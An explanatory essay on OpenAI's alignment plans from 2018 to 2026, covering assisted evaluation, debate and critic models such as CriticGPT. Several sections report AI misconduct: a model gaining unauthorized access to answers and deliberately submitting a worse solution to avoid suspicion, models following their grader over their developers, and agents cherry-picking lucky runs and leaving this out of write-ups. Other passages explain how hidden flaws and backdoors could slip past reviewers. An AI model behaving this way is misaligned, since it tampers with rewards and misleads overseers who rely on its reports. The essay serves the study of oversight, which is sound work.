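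The plan leaves out several of the agenda's safeguards, including model-based planning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to test possible plans before acting. Leike and colleagues wanted the reward model to score the predicted outcomes. A cooking robot could then discover that a recipe was poisonous without preparing it, and the user could give feedback on outcomes that had not happened.

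They also suggested training a separate model to block unacceptable actions. This safeguard, called a side-constraint, can be more reliable than a large penalty. If a robot loses 100 points for breaking a valuable machine but gains 150 by doing so, it still ends up with 50 more points. A side-constraint blocks the action no matter how many points it would earn. However, people have to know which actions are dangerous, and the researchers proposed using recursive reward modeling to help them with that too.

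These ideas suit an agent that acts in the world better than a model whose summary a person reads before using it. Their absence from the plan may therefore simply reflect the change in the kind of system. But the underlying problem returns when a model writes software. In December 2022, Leike asked how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if the evaluator is not allowed to run the code. An evaluator should avoid running code that might break out of its test environment. He thought that in some cases it could be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

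The 2022 plan also omits the safety certificates that the 2018 agenda proposed to help convince third parties that a system was trustworthy. A certificate might record the system's score on a secret test held by someone else, or contain a formal, computer-checkable proof that the system meets a precise specification. By 2018, researchers could already verify some properties of networks with over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought that proofs about practical agents might soon be possible.

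In its 2022 plan, OpenAI promised to be transparent about how well its alignment techniques worked, but it didn't mention certificates or formal verification. In 2018, formal proofs were supposed to show that an AI system was safe. Leike's December 2022 post instead described an AI that proves mathematical statements, with a conventional program checking each proof, as an example of a fairly safe system that could help with alignment research. The proofs would be valuable partly because people wouldn't have to trust the system that produced them.

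OpenAI itself acknowledged that the plan underemphasized robustness, which concerns how systems behave in unusual or hostile conditions, and interpretability, which concerns what happens inside them. It was underinvesting in both areas and invited researchers in them to apply for jobs. The 2018 agenda had treated interpretability as one of the main ways to establish trust in an agent, and had recommended training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model. Underemphasizing these subjects is more serious than omitting model-based planning, because the move to language models had not made either of them less important.

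### A contest instead of a proof

The plan also lacks the chain from A(1) to A(k) and its argument by induction. In a 2023 forum exchange, Leike described a different basis for trust. He said the important question was whether a smart AI system could sneak something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated human supervisor helped by a similarly smart system. Christiano described this as a claim about the balance between offence and defence.

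Suppose a model writes a payment program and hides a flaw in it that lets someone steal money. An assistant of about the same ability searches the program and reports suspicious lines to a person. The model has to hide every sign of the flaw, while the assistant only has to find one and explain it. If assistants usually succeed at this, people can supervise a model without first building a long chain of weaker models.

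Researchers can directly test whether assistance helps people find flaws by planting some and counting how many an assisted person finds, as Saunders and colleagues did with misleading summaries. The results apply only to the models tested, so researchers have to repeat the test whenever the models improve. The 2018 agenda's induction argument, by contrast, offered a reason for confidence at every level, provided its assumptions held. The test also requires an assistant that reports the flaws it detects. If the assistant is a copy of the model that hid a flaw, it may hide that flaw too.

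### Did OpenAI drop the recursion?

Taken on its own, OpenAI's plan describes its main direction with only one layer of help, in which a model assists a person who evaluates a model's work. None of its examples involves an assistant trained with the help of an earlier assistant. The book project used several levels of summaries, but the plan mentions only that chapter summaries help people evaluate a summary of the book. The plan's claim that this direction is "based on RRM" is accurate about the assistance but overstates the recursion.

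The loop in the 2022 plan is in its third pillar, where AI systems help people find better ways to align their successors, which can then do the same for the next generation. Each generation can help invent a new training procedure, whereas the 2018 chain used the same procedure for every agent. OpenAI had arguably replaced recursive evaluation with recursive research and kept a single layer of assistance to supervise it.

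Leike's later statements suggest a different explanation, that he had postponed the recursion until tasks required it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published four months after the plan, he expected a setup like recursive reward modeling to produce systems that could do fairly hard tasks while people could still "recursively evaluate everything", as the 2018 agenda had proposed.

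He described the levels in more detail in his February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, in which he drew the graph of human and AI abilities. Level one contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves, so RLHF is enough. At level two, people need an assistant, but they can evaluate its work without help. At level three, they need a level-two assistant, whose work they can evaluate only with help from a level-one assistant.

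In Leike's example, a model writes a large program and an assistant looks for bugs. If the assistant can point to the faulty line and explain what goes wrong, a person can confirm the bug, and writing the program is a level-two task. But some bugs appear only in complicated circumstances, and the assistant may have to write a long test to demonstrate one. The person then has to know whether the test is correct, and may need another assistant to look for bugs in it, which would make writing the original program a level-three task.

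The example also suggests why OpenAI hadn't needed the recursion yet. A critique of a short summary is usually a sentence or two, and a person can easily check it against the text, so a second assistant would have little to do. Leike gave a similar explanation in the 2023 forum discussion, guessing that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. His team had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. He also thought researchers had little interest in further toy experiments.

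When someone in the audience proposed building only systems whose output stays at level two, Leike agreed that this "would get us very far". In alignment research, he said, level two would let people supervise any work whose flaws they would recognize once an assistant pointed them out. Level three would add research that is harder to refute, where the objections themselves need expert checking. Leike expected people to get worse at evaluation as the levels rose, and compared this with human institutions, which often fail at their intended purpose. For instance, he doubted that anyone had a good system for judging economic policy.

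Leike seems to have intended to postpone the recursion, since he kept describing it after he left OpenAI for Anthropic. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) still included assistants whose work people evaluate with the help of other assistants, alongside research on generalization, which concerns how well training carries over to new tasks. But he no longer had a long chain of assistants in mind. In 2019 he had guessed three to five levels would be enough for many tasks, and by 2023 he was emphasizing how much people could do with two.

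"Dropped" describes OpenAI's published commitments more accurately. The plan doesn't promise a second layer of assistance or give a test for when one would be necessary. A company could follow the plan and train better and better critics without ever using one assistant to help people train another.

Leaving the second layer until later also assumes that people will notice when they need it. In the 2023 talk, Leike called this a core open problem. A model may be better than its evaluators at judging how hard a task is to check. It could behave well on everything they can evaluate at level three, then recognize a level-four task and conclude that it no longer has to.

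Leike's partial answer was to recursively evaluate a random sample of the assistants' work. Checking everything would quickly become too much work. If every judgement relied on ten reports, and every report needed ten more to check it, three levels would produce more than a thousand reports for a single result. Random checks take much less work, and a model that can't predict them has an incentive to behave well every time. But the checks still have to go deep enough to expose a bad answer, and Leike said he didn't really know how people would tell which level a task was on.

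## Problems the plan inherited, and the replies to them

Even a single layer of assisted evaluation depends on ordinary reward modeling working. In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues listed five challenges that could keep reward modeling from working. People might not be able to give enough feedback, and the reward model might fail on inputs unlike its training data. Agents might find loopholes in the reward model, or cause a disaster before anyone could teach them not to. Finally, an agent trained on a correct reward might still not behave as the reward specifies.

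Language models made some of these problems much easier and at least one harder. Other objections concern the evaluation premise, which must hold for alignment research if the 2022 plan is to work.

### How much feedback, and on what

With unlimited feedback, a reward model could be a table listing the correct reward for every situation. In practice, the question is how accurate it can become with the feedback people can afford. Language models eased this challenge more than any of the others. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that InstructGPT's training used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every episode by hand. The 2022 plan accordingly treats the low cost of feedback as a success to build on.

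Those labels came from people who could judge an ordinary answer fairly quickly, but research takes much longer to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work. They could study only two papers because such reviews need experts and take days. If each review took two days, 50,000 comparisons, each requiring reviews of two papers, would take one person 200,000 working days, or about 800 years. By 2026, feedback was easy to collect for everyday tasks, but not for the research that people were meant to evaluate under OpenAI's plan.

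The second challenge was the feedback distribution. A reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has not yet reached, so that it draws the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. Leike and colleagues said they did not know what a principled solution would look like. They suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a person, or training on a wide enough range of cases.

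Language models generalize far better than the game-playing agents of 2018 did. InstructGPT even learned to follow instructions in foreign languages. OpenAI did not discuss the challenge directly in its 2022 plan, but four months later Leike argued against relying on generalization. He wrote that developers who stop evaluating a system and trust it to generalize are "flying blind", because they cannot notice when it stops working. He wanted people to evaluate a random sample of all the tasks a system does, including after release, so that the reward model would only have to generalize between tasks of the same kind.

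That is sensible, but it requires that people can judge the sampled tasks, and it doesn't reveal why a system behaved well on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which looked the same during training. Levels with the coin in different places would expose this mistake, but some mistakes are harder to expose by varying the tasks.

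### Disasters that an agent must never try

Unlike a simulated robot, which can start again after falling over, an assistant cannot take back a disastrous email, so it has to learn to avoid such emails without ever sending one. Leike and colleagues called this the challenge of unacceptable outcomes. They also wanted agents to stay safe when conditions changed or someone deliberately fed them misleading inputs.

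In 2022, language models seemed to avoid much of the problem because a person could read a model's proposal before anyone acted on it. Leike thought a model could do alignment research without internet access, persistent memory, contact with many people or permission to run arbitrary code. He expected these limits to add a margin of safety for a while, but not to contain a very smart system that was trying to escape.

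By 2026, researchers were giving up some of that margin to find out what agents could do. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent its own computer, access to the open web, an email account and credit for renting processors. The agents could hardly have run hundreds of experiments without these. The 2022 safeguards came largely from how people used language models, but an agent that runs its own experiments needs something closer to the protections in the 2018 agenda.

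### When the grader becomes the target

Leike and colleagues worried most about reward hacking. They divided it into reward gaming, where an agent exploits a mistake in the reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They called gaming "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach. Their example of tampering was a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to raise its own score.

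Tampering now looks less contrived. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented in 2026, in which its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Unlike an Atari agent, which has no information about reward models, a language model is trained on internet text that includes descriptions of how developers train and test language models. The broad knowledge that made human values easier to teach can therefore also help a model predict what its grader, the automated process that scores its output, is likely to reward.

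Højmark and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wanted to measure how far a model follows its grader instead of its developers. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so they changed what the model believed about the grader.

They took saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. In the test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

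A copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with invented style preferences, such as users liking one kind of loop and the grader another. The grader's influence tended to grow over the training run. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the effect changed comparatively little. This counts against the simpler explanation that the later copy had just absorbed the documents better.

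These figures show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader as a side effect. They don't show how often a released model would break a promise, since developers normally add safety training. In versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

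The 2022 plan's main answer to reward hacking was to help evaluators notice bad work. A model that follows a better grader will behave better while it is being graded, but better grading does not give the model any goal beyond satisfying the grader. Further training may not help either, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments earns as much reward as one that does what its developers want. Leike proposed that every system should always have some chance of being supervised. This partly addresses the problem, provided that the model cannot detect when it is unsupervised and the supervision is good.

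The o3 results are also relevant to the last of the five challenges, the reward-result gap. This is the difference between the reward model an agent was trained on and the reward function that would best explain its behaviour. In 2018 Leike and colleagues mostly had ordinary causes in mind, such as rewards that came too rarely or an agent that explored too little. Language models ease these problems because they can already produce sensible attempts before reinforcement learning begins.

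The agenda had also presented a separate reward model as a reason to trust the agent, arguing that people who understand the reward model know what the agent is trying to accomplish. That does not follow if two agents can earn the same reward in training but act differently once the grader and the developers want different things.

OpenAI conceded in its plan that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to producing a good training signal, though it thought such a signal would still be necessary. In December 2022 Leike had not seen a convincing case of a language model developing a goal of its own that differed from its training objective. If one did, he thought, developers with a reward function they could trust might catch the change as it happened and retrain the model. The o3 experiment does not quite provide such a case, because it does not establish whether a model follows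 the grader for its own sake or for some further purpose. But it makes his remedy look less simple, because evaluators would have little to detect in a model that follows its grader.

### What peer review can show

All of this concerns training on judgements that are already sound, whereas the evaluation premise concerns whether people can soundly judge difficult work.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike supported the claim that evaluation is easier than generation with everyday examples as well as the comparison of P and NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working, and Leike argued that firms would stop doing so if the results were no better than chance.

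Football matches and phones are fairly easy to judge, because a match has a score and a phone's owner finds out how long the battery lasts. Leike's own counterexample, nutritional supplements, is closer to the worrying case. Customers don't have the laboratory equipment needed to test a supplement, and many supplements lack the ingredients or the benefits they advertise.

Peer review is the most relevant comparison. Leike's figure of 77% agreement comes from a NeurIPS experiment. Kirgis and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of experiment, that peer review is a weak measure of quality. They note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were run again.

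Both descriptions can be true. Suppose two committees review the same 100 papers and each accepts 24. They accept 12 in common, and each accepts another 12 that the other rejects. The committees then disagree about 24 papers and agree about 76, even though each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Committees choosing at random would have accepted only about six papers in common, so the reviewers were detecting some difference between the papers, but an author could not tell from one acceptance whether the paper was good.

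Leike also cited 94% agreement about accepting the most highly rated papers. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were in contention, because committees that rarely award a distinction will mostly agree about which papers don't get it. NeurIPS also does not ask reviewers to verify every line.

Leike named several tasks for which the premise fails because they are easier to do than to evaluate. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognizing that the encrypted data contains one is practically impossible without the key.

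A more serious exception is work designed to fool the evaluator. Go programs that outplay any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In Leike's example from alignment research, an AI system writes code for training a new model and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses. That alone can plant a hidden behaviour in the new model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will see nothing wrong. The NeurIPS figures are little help here, because they come from authors who mostly wanted their results to be right.

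Code that is too dangerous to run raises a related difficulty. Leike pointed to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. The theorem does not rule out checking a particular program, especially one written to be easy to check, but it gives no reason to expect the reviewer of a hostile program to have the advantage.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

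In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest argument can defeat an honest critic who knows it is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It had come up in experiments where people debated each other.

The standard example uses the number 8,633, which is 89 times 97. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and breaks the claim into nine smaller ones: that it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 92. The ranges can stop there because a number that isn't prime always has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root. The first eight claims are true, but the last, covering 81 to 92, is false, and an opponent can refute it by naming 89.

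When the number has 600 digits and is the product of two enormous primes, the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that it is not prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds factors of that size in a reasonable time. Both debaters therefore know that one of the smaller claims is false, but not which one. If the dishonest debater splits the range into ten parts each time, an opponent who guesses has one chance in ten of choosing the right part in the first round and one in a thousand of doing so three times in a row. Finding the factor would take hundreds of rounds, so the judge sees only an opponent who keeps failing to find a mistake.

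Leike replied that people could supervise this particular task. Once someone explains to them why the Miller-Rabin test works, they can accept its result as evidence without seeing a factor. He is right about primes, because mathematicians had already found a quick method for testing them. He conceded that other tasks might have no such method, and that recursive reward modeling would not work well on tasks that are no easier to judge than to do.

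There may be good reason to expect such tasks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes the form of an argument that an AI system can follow from the form that a person can check. The first might take only a few steps when the second is too long for any system to write out. Debate is meant to avoid this problem by exploring only a small part of the long form, but that also makes it vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

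*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one of them for the next round and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns more for exposing a larger error but loses if it gets the direction wrong. A person judges the last claim.

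In the huge-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. An honest critic under the old rules also knew this but could not use it. To gain an advantage, the prover must find a claim whose estimate is badly wrong. Without knowing a factor, it will usually pick a true claim, and the estimator's 90% probability that the claim is true will be off by only ten points.

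Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average reward small in this way without using vastly more computing power than the prover. But each additional smaller claim per round multiplies the amount of computing in their proof by at least eight.

The protection has a price for honest provers, because an estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. The guarantee for true arguments therefore applies only if they are stable:

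P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims changes from true to false or the reverse, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion requires reversing the findings of a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn it.

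The protocol rejects a true claim if every available way of breaking it up is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe mistake to make. The restriction suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but it is a bigger problem for a long mathematical proof or a computer program, which can depend on every step. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. The result is encouraging as theory, but it does not show that actual training would produce players as good as those in the proof.

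### A drug that works for unknown reasons

A model may also contain information that it cannot explain. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge."

In the usual example, an AI system is extremely good at predicting what happens in the human body but cannot explain its predictions in terms people understand. It designs a new drug. An assistant of similar ability examines the design but cannot explain it either. People can run a clinical trial, but it won't detect a side effect that takes decades to appear. Judging the drug is then no easier than designing it, even with the assistant's help.

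Leike replied that people should throw the work out. He imagined a model that writes a program relying on some large number being prime, without offering evidence that it is. The assistant does not need to know whether the number is prime. It only has to point out that the evidence is missing, so that people can reject the program. They should reject it whether the model had a reliable hunch or was trying to slip in a bug.

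Rejecting good work adds to the alignment tax, since people then have to use a slower program or do the task themselves. Leike thought this was tolerable for automated alignment research, and he doubted that the problem was common because the discriminator-critique gap was small.

The reply works well for software, where people can often ask for a version that is easier to check. It works less well for the drug, because if a company rejects a cure that nobody can explain, a competitor may sell a similar one. The rule also relies on people noticing missing evidence, which is difficult when a report contains plenty of evidence for everything except the point that matters.

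### Reviewing research by AI agents in 2026

In 2022 these arguments were about systems that did not yet exist. Four years later, researchers could ask AI agents to carry out whole research projects and see how hard the results were to judge.

Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did nearly all the engineering on their own, but the human reviewers rejected both papers without hesitation, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one project, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training set. It tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed it concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

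The agents could ask another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, to review their work. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. In its final report on the same project, it raised nearly the same objection as the human expert. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, as the evaluation premise would predict.

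They also explain why it is only a sign. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviews mixed the fatal problems with many trivial ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats. When one outside reviewing tool was more generous than the others, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Both human reviewers complained that the papers were hard to read, which makes any evaluation slower.

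A favourable review doesn't prove much either. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the fourth passed review by people and AI systems at an experimental conference that required AI authors. Readers who knew only about the accepted paper would get quite a different impression from those who knew about all four attempts.

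Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Agents were less scrupulous in another test that year. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

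Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. If scores differ only by chance, the best of 20 runs will on average score almost two standard deviations above the mean, which can easily be mistaken for progress. The models' private reasoning showed that they knew this selection would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

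Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem lay in what the models had omitted, so a reviewer who checked every sentence might still have missed it. The researchers found it by reading the record of what the models had done. In a further test, the newer GPT-6 Astra got a better score by partly rebuilding the published human method, which it evidently remembered. It did not mention where the idea came from, but the evaluators recognized the method because they had chosen it themselves.

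The two studies cover three research questions and a handful of models, too few to show how often agents mislead people. The question still matters for the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on Epoch's own work. The two studies are awkward for the 2022 plan because the reviewers needed much more than the finished paper. They had either months of experience with the exact question, or a full record of the experiments and a known answer to compare with. The 2018 agenda treated feedback on an agent's reasoning as optional, but it looks close to necessary for research of this kind.

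### Can the judge be trusted?

In the comments under Vika's 2018 post, Wei Dai objected that people's judgement may fail once a powerful AI system changes their surroundings. He noted that the agenda's section on reward hacking did not mention this possibility. The objection matters for every scheme described here, because each eventually relies on a person to decide something.

Leike had left the problem out of the agenda because he considered aligning one agent with one user the hardest technical part of alignment. But he thought people who supervise an AI system should at least realize when their judgement has become unreliable, and then ask for help or fall back on another process.

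Wei Dai answered with an analogy in which the user is an AI system. This user has learned preferences that make sense in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it answers "I don't know" or extrapolates at random. A second system, trying to help, pursues those preferences in situations where they are mostly noise. The second system is aligned by a simple definition, so Wei Dai doubted that anyone could even define alignment with a single user without saying how to handle the user's mistakes.

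He was willing to accept a more modest defence of the agenda, that researchers should first learn to align an agent with a user they assume is reliable. But he thought they should then say clearly which problems would remain, so that alignment did not look easier than it was.

The objection also applies to the later work. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats the human verdict in the last round as correct. Kirgis and colleagues chose reviewers who knew their subjects unusually well, but a system that does alignment research better than people would eventually produce work on which nobody has that kind of experience. In the 2022 plan's list of limitations, OpenAI warns that assisted evaluation could amplify biases in the AI assistant but does not mention biases in the person the assistant is helping.

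## Critics for code and assisted human reviewers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI restated its alignment plan in July 2023 and gave itself four years to carry it out. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The goal was still to build an automated alignment researcher, now described as "roughly human-level", that would help align systems much smarter than people.

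The plan still included assisted evaluation, now called scalable oversight, though the announcement doesn't mention recursive reward modeling. The announcement also puts more emphasis on robustness and interpretability, which OpenAI had admitted in 2022 to neglecting.

### A second route

The announcement discusses generalization alongside assisted evaluation. OpenAI wanted to understand and control how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks that people cannot supervise.

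Seven months earlier, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike had warned against relying on generalization without a much better reason than that it "seems to work really well". Research on generalization might supply such a reason, so the two positions are compatible. But generalization, which in 2022 was mainly a way to reduce the work of evaluation, had become by 2023 a possible way to train models on tasks that nobody could evaluate.

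The main result came in December 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained GPT-4 on the flawed labels of a model about as capable as GPT-2, and measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score GPT-4 reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. Students typically recovered half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% of it when the training also encouraged them to predict confidently. The method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Burns and colleagues also warned that superhuman abilities might be harder to draw out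 this way than human-level ones, because GPT-4's training data already included plenty of human-level work.

A LessWrong post, *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, describes assisted evaluation and weak-to-strong generalization as "orthogonal approaches to the same problem". Assisted evaluation makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization improves what a model learns from a weak supervisor. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike explained how the two might fit together. A model could learn to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, then apply the same concept of truth to questions they can't. Better assistants would let people answer more of the training questions and check some of the harder answers afterwards.

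### Bugs inserted on purpose

OpenAI's largest published test of assisted evaluation appeared in June 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Leike had managed the team behind the work, but he left for Anthropic in May 2024, the same month OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

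CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT caught a real security hole in this check, which would also accept files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old". McAleese and colleagues considered some of the other complaints in the same review overstated.

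Training a critic like this requires people who can tell good critiques from bad ones. With ordinary code they often can't, because they may not be able to check an obscure claim or notice a bug the critique missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Leike had described a similar method in December 2022, in which researchers deliberately make a model's response better or worse and measure how well people notice the change.

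The contractors could try an existing critic while they worked. The researchers asked them to make each bug hard enough that the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug. Because they had inserted the bug, they could easily see whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. When they used only unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

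This method is close to how the 2018 agenda would train the first assistant, A(1), since the person judging the critique needs no help, though only because they already know the answer. The method is limited to bugs that a person can think of and insert, unless the critic also learns to find other kinds.

Long critiques catch more bugs and also contain more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the model write 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

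total = reward model's score + m × number of passages quoted

The number m sets how much extra length adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique that quotes two passages scores 1.0 and one that quotes four scores 0.7. If m is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. If m is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one wins. The researchers could therefore make the critic more or less cautious without retraining it.

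### What the critic caught and what it made up

The human reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' Python experience. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code or look things up. Other contractors rated the reviews without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more bugs than the human reviewers did, and so did an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to find.

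CriticGPT was trained on bugs that people had inserted into code, so the researchers also tested it on ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had previously caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's critiques 63% of the time. These bugs were easier for people to find, since the test included only ones that a person had already caught.

In the test of human-AI teams, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Raters preferred the teams' reviews to those of people working alone 60% of the time. The teams were also much less likely to leave out a serious problem.

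Teams of human reviewers and CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, and the teams fell in between because the reviewers often deleted its comments. Whether a team is better than CriticGPT alone therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between thoroughness and false alarms would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate dataset for each balance and train a model on it, which was too expensive.

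In its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that people sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing a bug that CriticGPT had made up.

A further test used ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. But identifying answers that need another review is useful in itself, and CriticGPT had learned to do it mostly from code.

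The experiment also cast doubt on the discriminator-critique gap, which compares a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to state them. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognize code with inserted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Because the discriminator missed so many bugs that critics could describe, it is a poor measure of what a model can detect. The small gaps that reassured Leike in 2022 are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

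### From summaries to code

The code experiment removed several limits of the 2022 critique experiment. Because CriticGPT did more than imitate human critiques, it could learn to find problems its trainers would have missed. The code came from real requests to ChatGPT and took most of an hour to review, compared with about ten minutes for the material in the 2022 experiment. CriticGPT found bugs in the code more reliably than experienced programmers did.

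The work was also limited to short programs that fitted in one file, and each comment concerned a mistake in one place. In large programs, a bug may come from how several distant parts work together.

Most importantly for recursive reward modeling, McAleese and colleagues did not use the assisted reviews to train a model to write better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve people's ratings, and that better ratings would improve a model trained on them. They noted that this might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If every reviewer gets help from the same critic, they may all make the same mistakes. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but the model learns to exploit consistent ones.

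OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to add similar critics to the process people use to label ChatGPT's training data. This step is part of the 2018 agenda but is missing from the published experiments. OpenAI didn't report in the announcement whether the change led to a better model.

### The coding tasks promised in 2022

OpenAI seems never to have released the hard-to-evaluate coding tasks it promised in its 2022 plan. McAleese and colleagues did not release their data either, because it came from the real data used to train ChatGPT.

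One experiment in an appendix to their paper comes close to what the plan had described. The researchers took difficult problems from programming competitions, where automatic tests show whether a solution is correct. They had ChatGPT attempt each problem repeatedly until it produced one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and they did worse on harder problems.

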